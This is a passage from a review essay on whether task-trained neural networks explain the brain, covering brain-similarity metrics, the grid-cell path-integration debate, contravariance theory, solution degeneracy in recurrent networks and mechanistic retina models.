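Gokce and colleagues also found that architecture mattered a great deal for networks trained on few pictures and much less for those trained on many. A small recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex did well after very little training. Transformers, a general-purpose architecture with less built-in knowledge about images, started badly but eventually overtook it. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, a study of the human visual cortex, had already reported that different architectures predicted each brain region equally well after training and fitting.

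Different networks may score similarly because hard tasks force them into similar solutions, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes. That would support explaining the brain by the tasks it performs. Alternatively, the score may be too coarse to detect the differences between the networks.

Storrs and Kriegeskorte point out that networks with random weights explain a small but significant part of the activity in sensory areas, as do models that use only the raw pixels. This happens because two photographs that are similar as images remain fairly similar after passing through random filters, and they also produce fairly similar responses in the brain. A fit above chance is therefore not evidence that a network learned what the brain learned. Only the improvement over an untrained copy of the same network can be attributed to training, so researchers now commonly include an untrained copy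 as a control.

*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained only to reproduce fMRI responses in regions selective for categories such as faces, bodies and words. They predicted responses to new images about as well as leading task-trained networks did. In 2014, searching for networks that recognised objects well had produced as good a fit to IT as searching for a good fit directly, which suggested that the task explained the fit. With much larger sets of recordings, a network can reach a similar fit without any task, so a good fit alone no longer shows that the task is the reason.

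Conclusions also depend on the measure. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compared the rankings of 88 networks on Brain-Score tests. Tests of the same area, such as V4 or IT, gave rankings more similar to each other than to those from other tests. A measure based on which of several objects people pick as the odd one out agreed more with scores for V1 than with other measures of behaviour, which is hard to explain. Agreement on which parts of a picture matter was not significantly related to any other measure. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports that what counts as a good score varies with the measure and the recordings, so a score of 0.7 on one test may be less impressive than 0.5 on another.

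Large differences between models remain despite these problems. Trained deep networks beat hand-designed models of higher visual areas on many measures and in several species. But small differences in rank between two modern networks probably mean very little.

### Controlled experiments and the texture problem

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, most of them psychologists, object to the whole approach. A high score on a set of photographs is a correlation, and a network can get one by using the wrong features. If planes in the photographs usually appear against the sky, a network that detects sky will predict the activity of a neuron that responds to planes. Psychologists would separate the two by showing a plane on grass and the sky without a plane. Bowers and colleagues think models of vision should be tested with experiments like these, which change one thing at a time. They also question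 whether the visual system is optimised to classify objects.

A well-known difference between people and standard networks trained on ImageNet is how they use texture. When a picture combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, while the networks usually call it an elephant. Both give the same answer for an ordinary photograph of a cat, so a test on ordinary photographs would miss the difference.

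Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, reviewed many such experiments on rapid object recognition and called deep networks "promising" but "not yet adequate" models of it. They distinguish a tool, which scientists use as a means to an end, from a model, which is a concrete version of a theory. They consider networks excellent tools, for example for designing stimuli, but argue that good predictions do not make a tool a theory of vision.

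Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply to several of these points. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) had argued that the match with IT comes disproportionately from the backgrounds of the pictures. Feather and colleagues answer that IT itself carries information about more than an object's category, so a good model of IT should too. They add that controlled experiments fit into their proposal as one more measure, and that networks have come closer to people on some tests where the gap used to be large.

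The reply about backgrounds is good, at least for pictures like those of 2014, where the background was random. The reply about controlled experiments is mostly a concession, since Bowers and colleagues are asking for such experiments to be included. The texture problem is also less damaging to the optimisation framework than to particular networks, because a network's preference for texture depends on its training. Linsley and colleagues showed that changing the objective can make networks rely on more human-like features. But anyone who claims that IT is optimised for recognising objects, and cites a network that recognises them by texture, still has to explain why the network relies on different features than people do.

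### Do layers line up with brain areas?

Part of the original appeal of these networks was that their layers matched the stages of the visual pathway in order. Sexton and Love's experiment calls that match into question. The usual method finds the layer that best predicts each brain area's activity. Sexton and Love instead put an area's activity into a layer and tested whether the rest of the network could use it. Even activity from early areas worked only in a late layer.

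One possible explanation is that early visual areas receive feedback from later ones, so recordings from the early areas contain information that a network without feedback has only in its late layers. If so, the network computes differently from the brain, even if its stages are in roughly the right order.

St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI responses in V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area learned representations that did not form a hierarchy, yet it still predicted the responses accurately. An ordered set of layers is therefore not necessary for a good fit, which weakens the case for a strict correspondence between network layers and visual areas.

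*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks with the same architecture and different training. In most of them, V4 matched a higher layer than V1 did, as expected. But the two areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or find vanishing points. Architecture alone does not produce the expected order, so where the order appears, it depends on the training.

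### As similar as two brains

Much of the disagreement comes from having no agreed standard of success. A model that accounts for half of the explainable variance can be judged a success or a failure, depending on what one expected. Feather and colleagues propose a standard called the NeuroAI Turing Test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's conversation can pass for a person's. Like Cao and Yamins, they ask that a model differ from a brain no more than two brains differ from each other. They add that a model of a whole organism should also match the organism's behaviour.

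To apply the test, a researcher chooses a measure and calculates the distances between every pair of animals and the distances between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no systematic difference between the two sets. The choice of measure depends on the question, and each measure gives a different version of the test.

Networks do better when their predictions are judged against how well one animal's brain responses predict another's. Feather and colleagues report that networks reach about 90% of that level in common tests of macaque IT and in the mouse visual cortex. They come close to it in the rat and mouse medial entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation, but fall well short in the auditory cortex, in language areas, and in part of the monkey frontal cortex during a task that requires predicting how objects will move.

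The standard is sensible, but a model can meet it because the data are poor. Noisy recordings make two brains look less alike than they are, which makes the standard easier to meet, and small samples also make it easier to meet. The 2014 study used only two monkeys, which gives two animal-to-animal distances (each monkey predicting the other) and two model-to-animal distances. Even if both of the model's distances were larger, chance alone would produce that order one time in six, so a rank-based test could not reject the model at the usual 5% level. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can make the test too lenient and conclude that experimenters need richer data.

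Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, show that passing this test may not be enough, even with ten people. They compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings of people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. With the weighted sum, the best networks predicted responses in almost every brain region at least as well as one person's brain predicts another's. Several very different networks practically tied for first place, including one trained to predict missing parts of videos, one trained to match pictures with captions, and one trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions.

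Each visual region in one person's brain predicts some regions of another person's brain well and others badly, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. So Höfling and colleagues also required a network layer that resembles a region to have the same pattern across all the regions. Using similarity analysis, they found that many top-ranked networks did not meet this requirement, and that networks with practically equal scores for a region could have very different patterns. At least some of the agreement between networks therefore arises because the measure is coarse.

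### What a good fit says about learning

If a network predicts a brain area's responses well, a simple readout can extract from the network much of the information that the area carries about the kind of pictures tested. This is a finding about the system after learning. It lets experimenters predict and steer the activity of neurons that nobody could predict before. It also somewhat supports the idea that the area serves a goal like the one the network was trained on, though this support is weaker when networks with quite different goals fit equally well.

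A network's fit to brain recordings reveals little about how the system came to respond as it does. One reason is that the recordings are predicted from a weighted sum of the units' activity, which discards information about individual connections, and a theory of plasticity has to explain which connections changed. Suppose a layer has activity u and fitted weights a. Mixing its units with any invertible matrix M changes the activity to Mu, but the weights aM⁻¹ then give exactly the same predictions, because aM⁻¹Mu = au. Apart from a small effect of the penalty on large weights, the score cannot distinguish the two layers, even though their units can have different responses and connections.

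The 2014 study found a correlation between how well networks sort objects and how well they predict IT, across several thousand networks whose filter weights were random numbers. The search adjusted only general settings, including the range from which those numbers came. Backpropagation therefore played no part in the correlation, although people often cite the study as support for the idea that the brain learns like a deep network.

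A good fit to brain recordings favours backpropagation over another learning rule only if networks trained with the other rule would fit worse. The large comparisons vary the architecture, objective, amount of data and training task, but not the learning rule. Since scores change little when researchers swap one architecture or objective for another, they are probably not very sensitive to the learning rule either.

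Recordings made before and after an animal learns a new task are more informative than recordings made only afterwards, because a learning rule predicts which neurons should change and in what direction. Two rules that lead to the same final state may reach it through different changes.

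## Computer experiments on whether a task determines the solution

Modellers mostly use a match between a trained network and brain recordings to conclude that neurons respond as they do because the brain has to do the network's task.

The conclusion follows only if training on the task reliably produces the brain-like feature, even when modellers change details the task leaves open, such as the type of unit or the random starting weights. It also requires that training on other plausible tasks does not produce the feature, because otherwise the match would support those tasks equally well.

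Suppose a feature appears in 5% of networks trained on one task and in 0.1% of networks trained on any other. Finding the feature in a brain would favour that task over any other by 50 to 1. But the task would not explain why the brain has the feature, since 95% of the networks trained on the task perform it without the feature.

Modellers can test for both by training many networks and changing one choice at a time. The fullest test and the longest argument so far concern grid cells.

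### Grid cells and path integration

A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when an animal is in one particular spot, or sometimes a few. A grid cell, in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots, which form a grid of equilateral triangles across the floor. Neuroscientists call this pattern hexagonal because each spot has six nearest neighbours. John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser won a Nobel Prize in 2014 for discovering these cells.

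Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, list four findings that a theory of grid cells should explain:

1. The firing pattern is hexagonal.
2. Grid cells come in modules. All the cells in a module have the same pattern, with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted, so that together they cover the floor.
3. Each animal has a handful of modules with different spacings.
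4. Some cells, called conjunctive cells, fire at the points of a grid only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

Most neuroscientists think grid cells are used for path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. A rat that runs north at 20 centimetres per second for three seconds is 60 centimetres north of where it started, and it can work this out in the dark.

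Hand-designed models called continuous attractor networks show how grid cells could do this. In these models, the cells excite and inhibit each other so that a pattern of activity sustains itself while the animal stands still. When the animal moves, the conjunctive cells shift the pattern in the direction of movement. Estimates of real connections between grid cells and conjunctive cells fit this arrangement. There is also evidence from interventions in mice. Removing a type of glutamate receptor from the region disrupts grid cells but leaves other position-sensitive cells intact, and the mice then path integrate badly.

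None of this explains why the brain uses hexagonal grids for this purpose. The designers of attractor networks choose connections that produce hexagons, so the hexagons are built into these models.

### Training networks to path integrate

In *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) set a network's connections by training. The network had 100 recurrently connected units, which send signals to each other and can carry information from one moment to the next. It received a simulated animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x- and y-coordinates. The objective function also penalised high activity and large weights.

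Some of the trained units fired in grid-like patterns, and others fired along the walls, like the border cells of animals. The wall-related units appeared early in training and the grid-like ones later, which is roughly the order in which such cells appear in young rats. But the grids were rectangular when the arena was square, whereas rats have hexagonal grids even in square rooms. Cueva and Wei suggested that laboratory rats might have hexagonal grids because they had lived in spaces of several shapes.

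In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that hexagonal grid-like units appeared in a larger network that had to output the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. They wrote that these units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Edvard Moser found it striking that a computer model "ended up with the grid pattern we know from biology", *The Scientist* reported.

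### Why some targets give hexagons

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues worked out when trained networks should develop grids, and what kind, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and, more fully, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They reanalysed Banino's network and found that its units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. The network also lost track of the animal once it left the training arena.

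Sorscher and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the training to prevent units from having negative firing rates and to penalise large weights. Many units then developed regular hexagonal grids, and the network could path integrate well beyond the walls. Its targets were place cells with a centre-surround profile, each active around one spot and suppressed in a ring around it.

The theory begins with a part of the problem that does not involve movement, which is how best to reproduce the activity of the place cells from the activity of one layer of units. For a single unit, the task is to minimise

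‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1

Here g is the unit's map, a list of its firing rates at every point on the floor, and P contains the target maps of all the place cells. The first term measures how much of the targets cannot be reproduced from g. The second, σ(g), penalises negative firing rates.

One can build any map by adding up striped waves, each with its own spacing and direction. If the place cells cover the floor evenly, the waves that help most are the ones that are strongest in the place cells' own maps. For a plain bump of width w (its standard deviation), the strength of a wave is proportional to

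exp(−w²k²/2)

where k is 2π divided by the spacing of the stripes. The strength is greatest at k = 0, which is constant activity with no stripes at all, so plain bumps give no reason to develop a pattern.

Now subtract a second bump that is twice as wide but has the same total volume. The strength becomes

exp(−w²k²/2) − exp(−4w²k²/2)

At k = 0 the terms cancel, and at high k both are close to zero, so the strongest waves are in between, at a spacing of about 6.5w. With bumps 12 centimetres wide, the best stripes are about 78 centimetres apart. Their direction makes no difference, so many combinations are equally good.

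Because firing rates cannot be negative, patterns with deep troughs fit badly, and this determines which pattern fits best. If we scale every pattern to a variance of 1, a single set of stripes dips to −1.41. Two sets at right angles, which make a square grid, dip to −2. Three sets at 60 degrees to each other dip only to −1.22 if their crests coincide. The crests then meet at the corners of equilateral triangles, so the unit in the example would fire in a hexagonal grid, at points about 90 centimetres apart.

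Sorscher and colleagues also used the theory to explain the rectangular grids. If the targets are wide compared with the arena, only a few long waves fit inside the arena, and these run parallel to the walls.

The theory held for three quite different networks, one of which did no path integration. That network had a single layer and took place cell activity as its input, with no information about movement, yet it developed hexagonal grids when its targets had a surround and its weights could not be negative. This is good evidence for the theory, but it counts against the claim that path integration explains the hexagons.

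Sorscher and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside their trained network. When they arranged its 4,096 units on a sheet so that neighbouring units fired in similar places, the average connection was excitatory at short range and inhibitory further away, as in the hand-designed models, but individual connections showed little structure. They noted that their training procedure was not meant to show how grid cells develop in an animal.

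### What happened in 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete measured how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the type of network, the function each unit applies, the training algorithm, the objective function, the target and the random seed.

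They counted a network as able to path integrate if it could locate the animal to within 10 centimetres. They counted it as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a high grid score, which measures how well a unit's map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees. Training every possible combination would have taken too much computing, so they concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells in earlier papers, which should have made grid cells more common.

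Most of the networks learned to path integrate, and few had a single grid-like unit. The target made the difference:

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units? |
|---|---|
| Coordinates (x and y, or distance and angle) | No |
| Plain bumps | No |
| A narrow bump minus a wide one of equal height | No |
| The same, with heights in the range where the theory allows grids | Rarely |
| A narrow bump minus a wide one, each scaled to the same total | More often, but not reliably |
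| The same, with bumps of various widths and several per place cell | No |

The formula for the strength of a wave explains why scaling matters. If two bumps are equally high and one is twice as wide, the wide one has four times the volume. Subtracting it leaves a large imbalance at k = 0, so constant activity is again stronger than any pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the earlier papers described bumps of equal height, but the code for those papers used bumps scaled to equal volume.

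The theory did less well at predicting when grids would appear. As predicted, no networks developed grids outside the range of heights it allows, but most networks inside the range had none either. In a dense search of that range, only one of 1,086 runs did better than the scaled bumps, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seed did badly.

Real place cells are most like the targets in the last row of the table, since their fields vary in size and many cells have several fields. Networks trained on those targets located the animal just as accurately but did not develop grids.

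Even the networks with grids lacked some important properties of grid cells. Nearly all had a single module, and its spacing grew with the width of the bump, as expected if the best spacing is a fixed multiple of that width. Because the programmer chooses the width, the spacing cannot count as a prediction about the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that these models would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if nobody had already known about them.

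More generally, they cautioned that different objectives can have the same best solution, and that one objective can have several best solutions. They expect networks to match brains more often in what a whole population represents, such as an animal's position, than in the tuning of single cells.

It was also puzzling that networks of this kind had predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex about as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the weighted sums used for such predictions simply work better when a network's activity varies in more independent directions, because there are then more distinct signals to combine. Networks whose activity varied in more independent directions did predict the mouse neurons better. Schaeffer and colleagues called this evidence preliminary, but other groups then found the same relationship in macaque vision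 and human hearing.

### The reply and the rejoinder

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that none of this contradicted their theory. They said hexagonal grids emerged robustly when the theory predicted them and did not emerge when it predicted none. They also claimed that plain bumps could produce grids with the right settings, and that their results did not depend on an exact bump width.

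*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) tested these claims. The code that produced grids from plain bumps used a more complicated network and dropout, which randomly switched off half the units during training. Without dropout, the grids disappeared, but the network path integrated as well as before. The reply had tried bump widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Between 8 and 20 centimetres, modest changes in width made grids appear or disappear. Networks that should have favoured hexagonal grids also developed square ones.

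The critics also questioned whether the theory's assumptions hold in animals. One assumption is that the place cells as a population cover the floor evenly, so the similarity between their activity at two points depends only on how far apart the points are. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing assumptions underlying a unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, checked this in 320 recording sessions and concluded that it probably does not hold. They also doubted that individual place cells have a suppressed surround.

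By this point, the two sides agreed on most of the facts, including that hexagonal grids depend on the target. The theory of Sorscher and colleagues remains the best explanation of why one target works and another fails. The two sides disagreed about whether to credit path integration with producing the grids, and the critics have the better argument. Training on path integration doesn't reliably produce hexagonal grids, since thousands of networks learned the task without them, and it isn't necessary, since networks that never path integrated developed them when they had the right target.

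The critics were less convincing when they stressed how delicate the settings were. Dorrell and Whittington point out that the brain could simply have those settings, and they see the lack of evidence for suppressed surrounds in real place cells as the more serious problem.

### What path integration does explain

Path integration still helps explain grid cells, but it explains a different feature of them than modellers first thought. In a corridor with 12 positions, a simple place code needs 12 cells, one for each position. A code with two modules needs only seven. In one module, three cells take turns along the corridor, so each fires at every third position. In the other, four cells take turns, so each fires at every fourth. Each of the 12 positions then has a different pair of active cells.

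This code is also easy to update after a step, because each module moves on to its next cell wherever the animal is in the corridor. Seven cells with irregular fields could also label 12 positions with distinct combinations, but the animal would have to learn separately how a step changes each combination.

Because the cells in a module share a pattern, positions one period of that pattern apart produce the same activity in all of them. A code that only had to represent position accurately would do better if different cells had rotated or stretched patterns, because some cells could then distinguish positions that others could not. Models that only have to encode position do something similar. When they produce hexagonal grids at all, the cells form two groups with orientations 30 degrees apart, unlike real modules. When modellers add path integration, the grids line up. The alignment of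 cells within a module is therefore good evidence that the code serves path integration.

It takes another ingredient to produce several modules. Dorrell and Whittington trace the single modules of most models to objectives that keep rewarding a network for making two positions more different, even when nobody could confuse them any more. They and their colleagues used an objective that includes the term

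exp(−d²/2s²)

where d is the difference between the patterns of activity at two positions, and s is a constant. Training tries to make this term small. Increasing d from 0 to s lowers it from 1 to 0.61, while increasing d from 3s to 4s lowers it only from 0.011 to 0.0003. Nearly all the benefit comes from separating positions that the code still confuses, and combinations of cells are good at that. They call this a nonlinear objective, because reading a position from a combination requires detecting that several cells are active together, which a weighted sum cannot do.

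When neurons are scarce and firing rates cannot be negative, the best code depends on both ingredients:

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field each | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

If there are more neurons than positions to tell apart, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases.

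Dorrell and Whittington conclude in their review that researchers now largely agree that grid cells encode position accurately, in a form that makes path integration easy and respects biological limits such as non-negative and low firing rates. Their group and Schaeffer's have both built models that develop several aligned modules from these principles, and the model from Schaeffer's group does so without place-cell targets. The critics' rejoinder also argued for combining path integration with a requirement for an accurate code. Sorscher, Khona and Schaeffer all read drafts of the review. The agreement therefore seems real, although Dorrell and Whittington have a stake in it because they proposed the objective that both successful models use.

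The theory has made some predictions beyond the features it was built to explain. It implies that modules should be at small angles to each other, which matches measurements. But most versions predict regular lattices in three dimensions, where real grid cells appear to have scattered fields.

No model of this kind explains all four findings. Models with several modules represent each movement as a separate set of weights and have no conjunctive cells. Standard recurrent networks show how velocity changes the activity, but their mechanism seems to differ from the brain's. In these networks, cells that fire in parallel bands track movement along one direction at a time, and the network can path integrate without its grid cells. The network builds grid cells from the band cells because its objective rewards grid cells. A network's units can therefore look like grid cells without doing what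 grid cells do in the brain.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that path integration does not constrain a network enough to determine its solution. According to what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, harder tasks leave fewer solutions for networks of a given size. If it holds, one would expect Schaeffer and colleagues' result from an easy task.

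Cao and Yamins stated the principle informally, without a precise measure of difficulty. Yamins and Aran Nayebi supplied one in *Contravariance Theory* and proved a version of the principle for layered networks. They distinguish two ways a layer of network A can match a layer of network B. In weak alignment, each unit in B equals a weighted sum of A's units plus a constant. Researchers usually measure this kind of match when they compare networks with brains. Strong alignment requires units to match one to one, apart from their scale.

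A weak match does not normally imply a strong one, because a weighted sum can mix units in any way, but their theorem gives conditions under which it does. Some units add up their inputs and turn a negative total into zero. The response of such a unit has a crease where the total passes through zero, flat on one side and sloping on the other.

Suppose network A has two units with totals x and y, and network B has two units with totals x + y and x − y. The layers align weakly before the units apply their function, because B's totals are weighted sums of A's. They no longer do afterwards, because A's outputs have creases along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, B's have creases along the diagonals, and no weighted sum can move a crease. If two networks' next layers also align weakly, their creases must be in the same places, so their units match one to one.

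This argument works only for units that matter to the task. The inputs must fall on both sides of a unit's crease, and the next layer must use the unit's output. Yamins and Nayebi therefore define the difficulty of a task for a layer as m, the smallest number of such units with which any network of that architecture can reach a given accuracy. If the layer has d units, then

share of units that match one to one ≥ m/d

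If a layer has 1,000 units and no network can do the task with fewer than 700, at least 70% of them must match.

The theorem still assumes that two neighbouring layers align weakly. A further result, called zippering, requires weak alignment only at the last layer. If the networks are minimal (roughly, no unit in a layer is redundant), then the layer before the last must align strongly, and so must each earlier layer in turn. The proof allows exceptions only when there are exact coincidences among the weights.

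Real networks match only approximately, and the mismatch can grow on the way back. If it can at most double with each layer, the guaranteed share of matching units n layers back is

1 − e² × 4ⁿ / ((1 − θ)² × d)

where e is the mismatch at the last layer and θ is how accurately two units must match to count. With 1,000 units per layer, e² = 0.01 and θ = 0.9, the guarantee is about 94% three layers back. Six layers back, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The doubling is only an illustration, because Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated how fast mismatches grow in standard networks.

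They describe convergence between brains and networks as probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. The proofs support this for pairs of artificial networks that meet the conditions. Some direct evidence also comes from networks trained from different random seeds to classify photographs, which come close to weak alignment at every layer when compared before the units apply their activation function.

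### Do brains and grid-cell networks meet the conditions?

It is much less clear that the theorems apply to a brain. Two networks trained on the same labels have matching last layers almost by construction. But an animal has no such layer, so experimenters would have to choose a brain area to use in its place. The best networks account for only about half of the explainable variance in IT, and that mismatch may be too large for the theorems to apply.

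Nobody knows whether brains are minimal either. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal circuits because they save energy. Grid cells don't seem to fit this idea, because a module contains thousands of cells, many of which have almost the same pattern and shift. Spare cells can also help an animal, for instance by averaging out noise or making up for cells that die.

The 11,000 networks trained on path integration do not refute the theorems, because they do not meet the theorems' conditions. Many had different targets, so their last layers need not match, and most were probably far larger than the task required. Cueva and Wei's network performed a version of the task with 100 units, while some of the grid-cell networks had 4,096. If 100 units were enough for the same task at the same accuracy, the theorem would guarantee a match for at most 100 of the 4,096 units.

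This shows a weakness in the contravariance principle as an empirical claim. Whenever networks trained on the same task turn out different, a defender can reply that the task was too easy. The measure m could prevent this, but only if researchers estimate it without checking whether networks converge, for example by removing units until performance drops or by retraining networks with narrower layers. Yamins and Nayebi recommend such tests and suspect that m is a fairly large share of the units in networks trained on demanding tasks. They also advise neuroscientists to study animals doing complicated, natural tasks, since simple laboratory tasks may have many solutions.

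Even if the principle is correct, it supports only part of the inference from a task to the brain. It implies that networks trained on the same hard task will be alike, but not that networks trained on different tasks will differ. Minyoung Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that networks trained on images and networks trained on text have partly similar representations, perhaps because pictures and sentences describe the same world. Yamins and Nayebi expect much more similarity within a task than between tasks. But the more alike networks trained on different tasks are, the less we can infer from a network's match with the brain about which task shaped the brain.

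### How much networks trained on one task differ

Several groups have measured these differences in recurrent networks, which neuroscientists often use as models of memory and decision-making. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions to the same task, even though they produced the same outputs during training. The solutions fell into a handful of types, and a network's activity in response to the training stimuli partly predicted its type. An experimenter might therefore be able to tell from ordinary recordings which type of solution an animal uses.

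Some features of a solution recur across training runs more than others. The networks in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) could produce several rhythms, and their internal structure differed between training runs. But in most runs, the units behind the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the other units. Training only one network would not have shown which features recur.

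Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison, in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and compared their behaviour, how their activity changed over time, and their weights. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar but their weights more different.

Yamins and Nayebi think their theory predicts this result, since networks can carry out the same computation with their units reordered or rescaled, or with some units redundant or unused. This explanation is reasonable, and the similar activity supports the contravariance principle. But the zippering theorem rules out redundant and unused units, so the result also suggests that ordinary trained networks are not minimal. The finding about weights matters more for theories of learning, because it shows that networks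 can become more alike in their activity while becoming less alike in their connections.

These comparisons probably understate the variety of possible solutions, because standard training tends to find the simpler ones. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find others. The method trains one network, then trains a second with a penalty for activity that a weighted sum of the first network's units could predict. Each later network is penalised in the same way for resembling any of the earlier ones.

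Ordinary networks tend to store information in a steady, self-sustaining pattern of activity or in one that changes very slowly. The alternative networks used neither mechanism on any of the tasks. They stored information in patterns that kept changing, and some of them did better than ordinary networks in difficult conditions absent from their training.

When a hundred networks trained in the standard way reach the same solution, the training method may therefore be part of the reason. A brain that learns by another rule might reach a solution that standard training seldom produces. To work out which solution a particular brain uses, modellers need information beyond the task itself, such as the circuit's cell types and how they connect.

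## Trained models whose parts correspond to identified neurons

Two groups have trained networks whose parts can be compared with identified neurons. One fitted a network to recordings from the salamander retina and then searched it for pathways that resemble known cells. The other took the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system from electron microscope images and trained only the quantities that the images don't show. Physiologists have studied both circuits for decades, so modellers could check how the networks worked as well as what they produced.

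### From a deep network to three pathways

In the retina, bipolar cells pass signals from the light-sensitive cells to the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells, most of them inhibitory, modify the signals on the way. ON cells respond to increases in light and OFF cells to decreases.

Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, analysed a retinal network of the kind that Chirimuuta discussed. The three-layer network had learned to predict ganglion cells' firing rates from films of natural scenes, almost as accurately as the randomness of the cells' responses allows. It also reproduced several responses that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli, although it had not been trained on those stimuli.

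One of these is the omitted stimulus response. If a screen flashes at a steady rate and a flash is then missing, some ganglion cells fire a large burst at a fixed delay after the flash was due. If the flashes come every 125 milliseconds instead of every 100, the time from the last flash to the burst grows by about 25 milliseconds. The retina must therefore keep some trace of the rhythm. An earlier model with one ON and one OFF pathway could reproduce this shift in the start of the burst but not in its peak. Another relied on bipolar cells whose activity oscillates in time with the flashes, but recordings from bipolar cells did not show this.

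To find out how the network does it, Tanaka and colleagues calculated how much each unit in the first layer contributes to the ganglion cell's response:

A = u × (average of ∂r/∂u as the stimulus goes from blank to full contrast)

Here A is the contribution, u is the unit's input at full contrast, r is the ganglion cell's firing rate, and ∂r/∂u is how strongly r depends on u. The formula averages ∂r/∂u over contrast because the response is nonlinear. Suppose a cell with a single input is silent until u reaches 1 and then fires at a rate of u − 1. If u is 3 at full contrast, the rate is 2. The sensitivity ∂r/∂u is 0 when the screen is blank and 1 at full contrast, and multiplying either number by 3 gives the wrong rate. As the contrast rises from zero to full, the sensitivity is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3, and 2/3 × 3 gives the correct rate of 2. With many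 units, the contributions add up exactly to the firing rate.

The first layer has 10,368 units, with eight filters that each cover 36 × 36 positions. A flash that fills the screen gives every copy of a filter the same input, so Tanaka and colleagues could add up the contributions of each filter's copies, leaving eight numbers at each moment. They then kept only the filters that contributed most, and three were enough to reproduce the effect.

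An OFF filter produces the small responses to the flashes, and two ON filters produce the burst. One ON filter acts early and adds up the last flash and the ones before it, so it contributes much more when the flashes come quickly. The other acts later and responds only to the last flash, so it contributes the same amount at any flash speed. The burst therefore peaks earlier after quick flashes than after slow ones, when the late filter dominates.

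Earlier work had found that units in this layer respond like bipolar cells. Tanaka and colleagues could therefore offer experimenters the testable hypothesis that three bipolar pathways with these filters produce the omitted stimulus response.

For three other responses, the same method led to mechanisms that physiologists had already proposed. Ganglion cells, for example, fire sooner after a large change in contrast than after a small one. In the reduced network, a fast OFF pathway excites the cell when the light dims, and a slower ON pathway then inhibits it. More dimming strengthens the inhibition, which cuts the response short and makes it peak earlier. These rediscoveries are fairly good evidence that the network and the retina work in similar ways, although the agreement with earlier models is only qualitative for the responses to moving bars.

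### Blocking inhibition in the mouse retina

The new hypothesis did less well. Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, showed mouse retinas trains of 12 dark flashes at rates from 6 to 16 per second. They then used strychnine to block glycine, the chemical some amacrine cells use to inhibit other cells. The ganglion cells still fired a burst when the flashes stopped, but its timing no longer followed the rhythm. In the 12 cells analysed, each extra millisecond between flashes delayed the burst by an average of 1.13 milliseconds before the drug and 0.07 milliseconds with it.

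This is hard to reconcile with a mechanism in which two excitatory pathways set the timing. Ebert and colleagues propose an inhibitory synapse that weakens with use. In their model, fast flashes weaken it by about 30% and slow flashes by only about 10%, so more inhibition remains after slow flashes and delays the burst. The model predicted that the burst would follow the rhythm less closely after five flashes than after 12, because the synapse would not have had time to settle. The experiment showed this effect, though it was smaller than in the model.

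The question is still open. Tanaka and colleagues worked with a network fitted to the salamander retina, which may use a different mechanism. Strychnine affects the whole retina, and no available method removes the weakening of a synapse without also changing its strength. According to the review *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, nobody has yet identified the specific cells involved.

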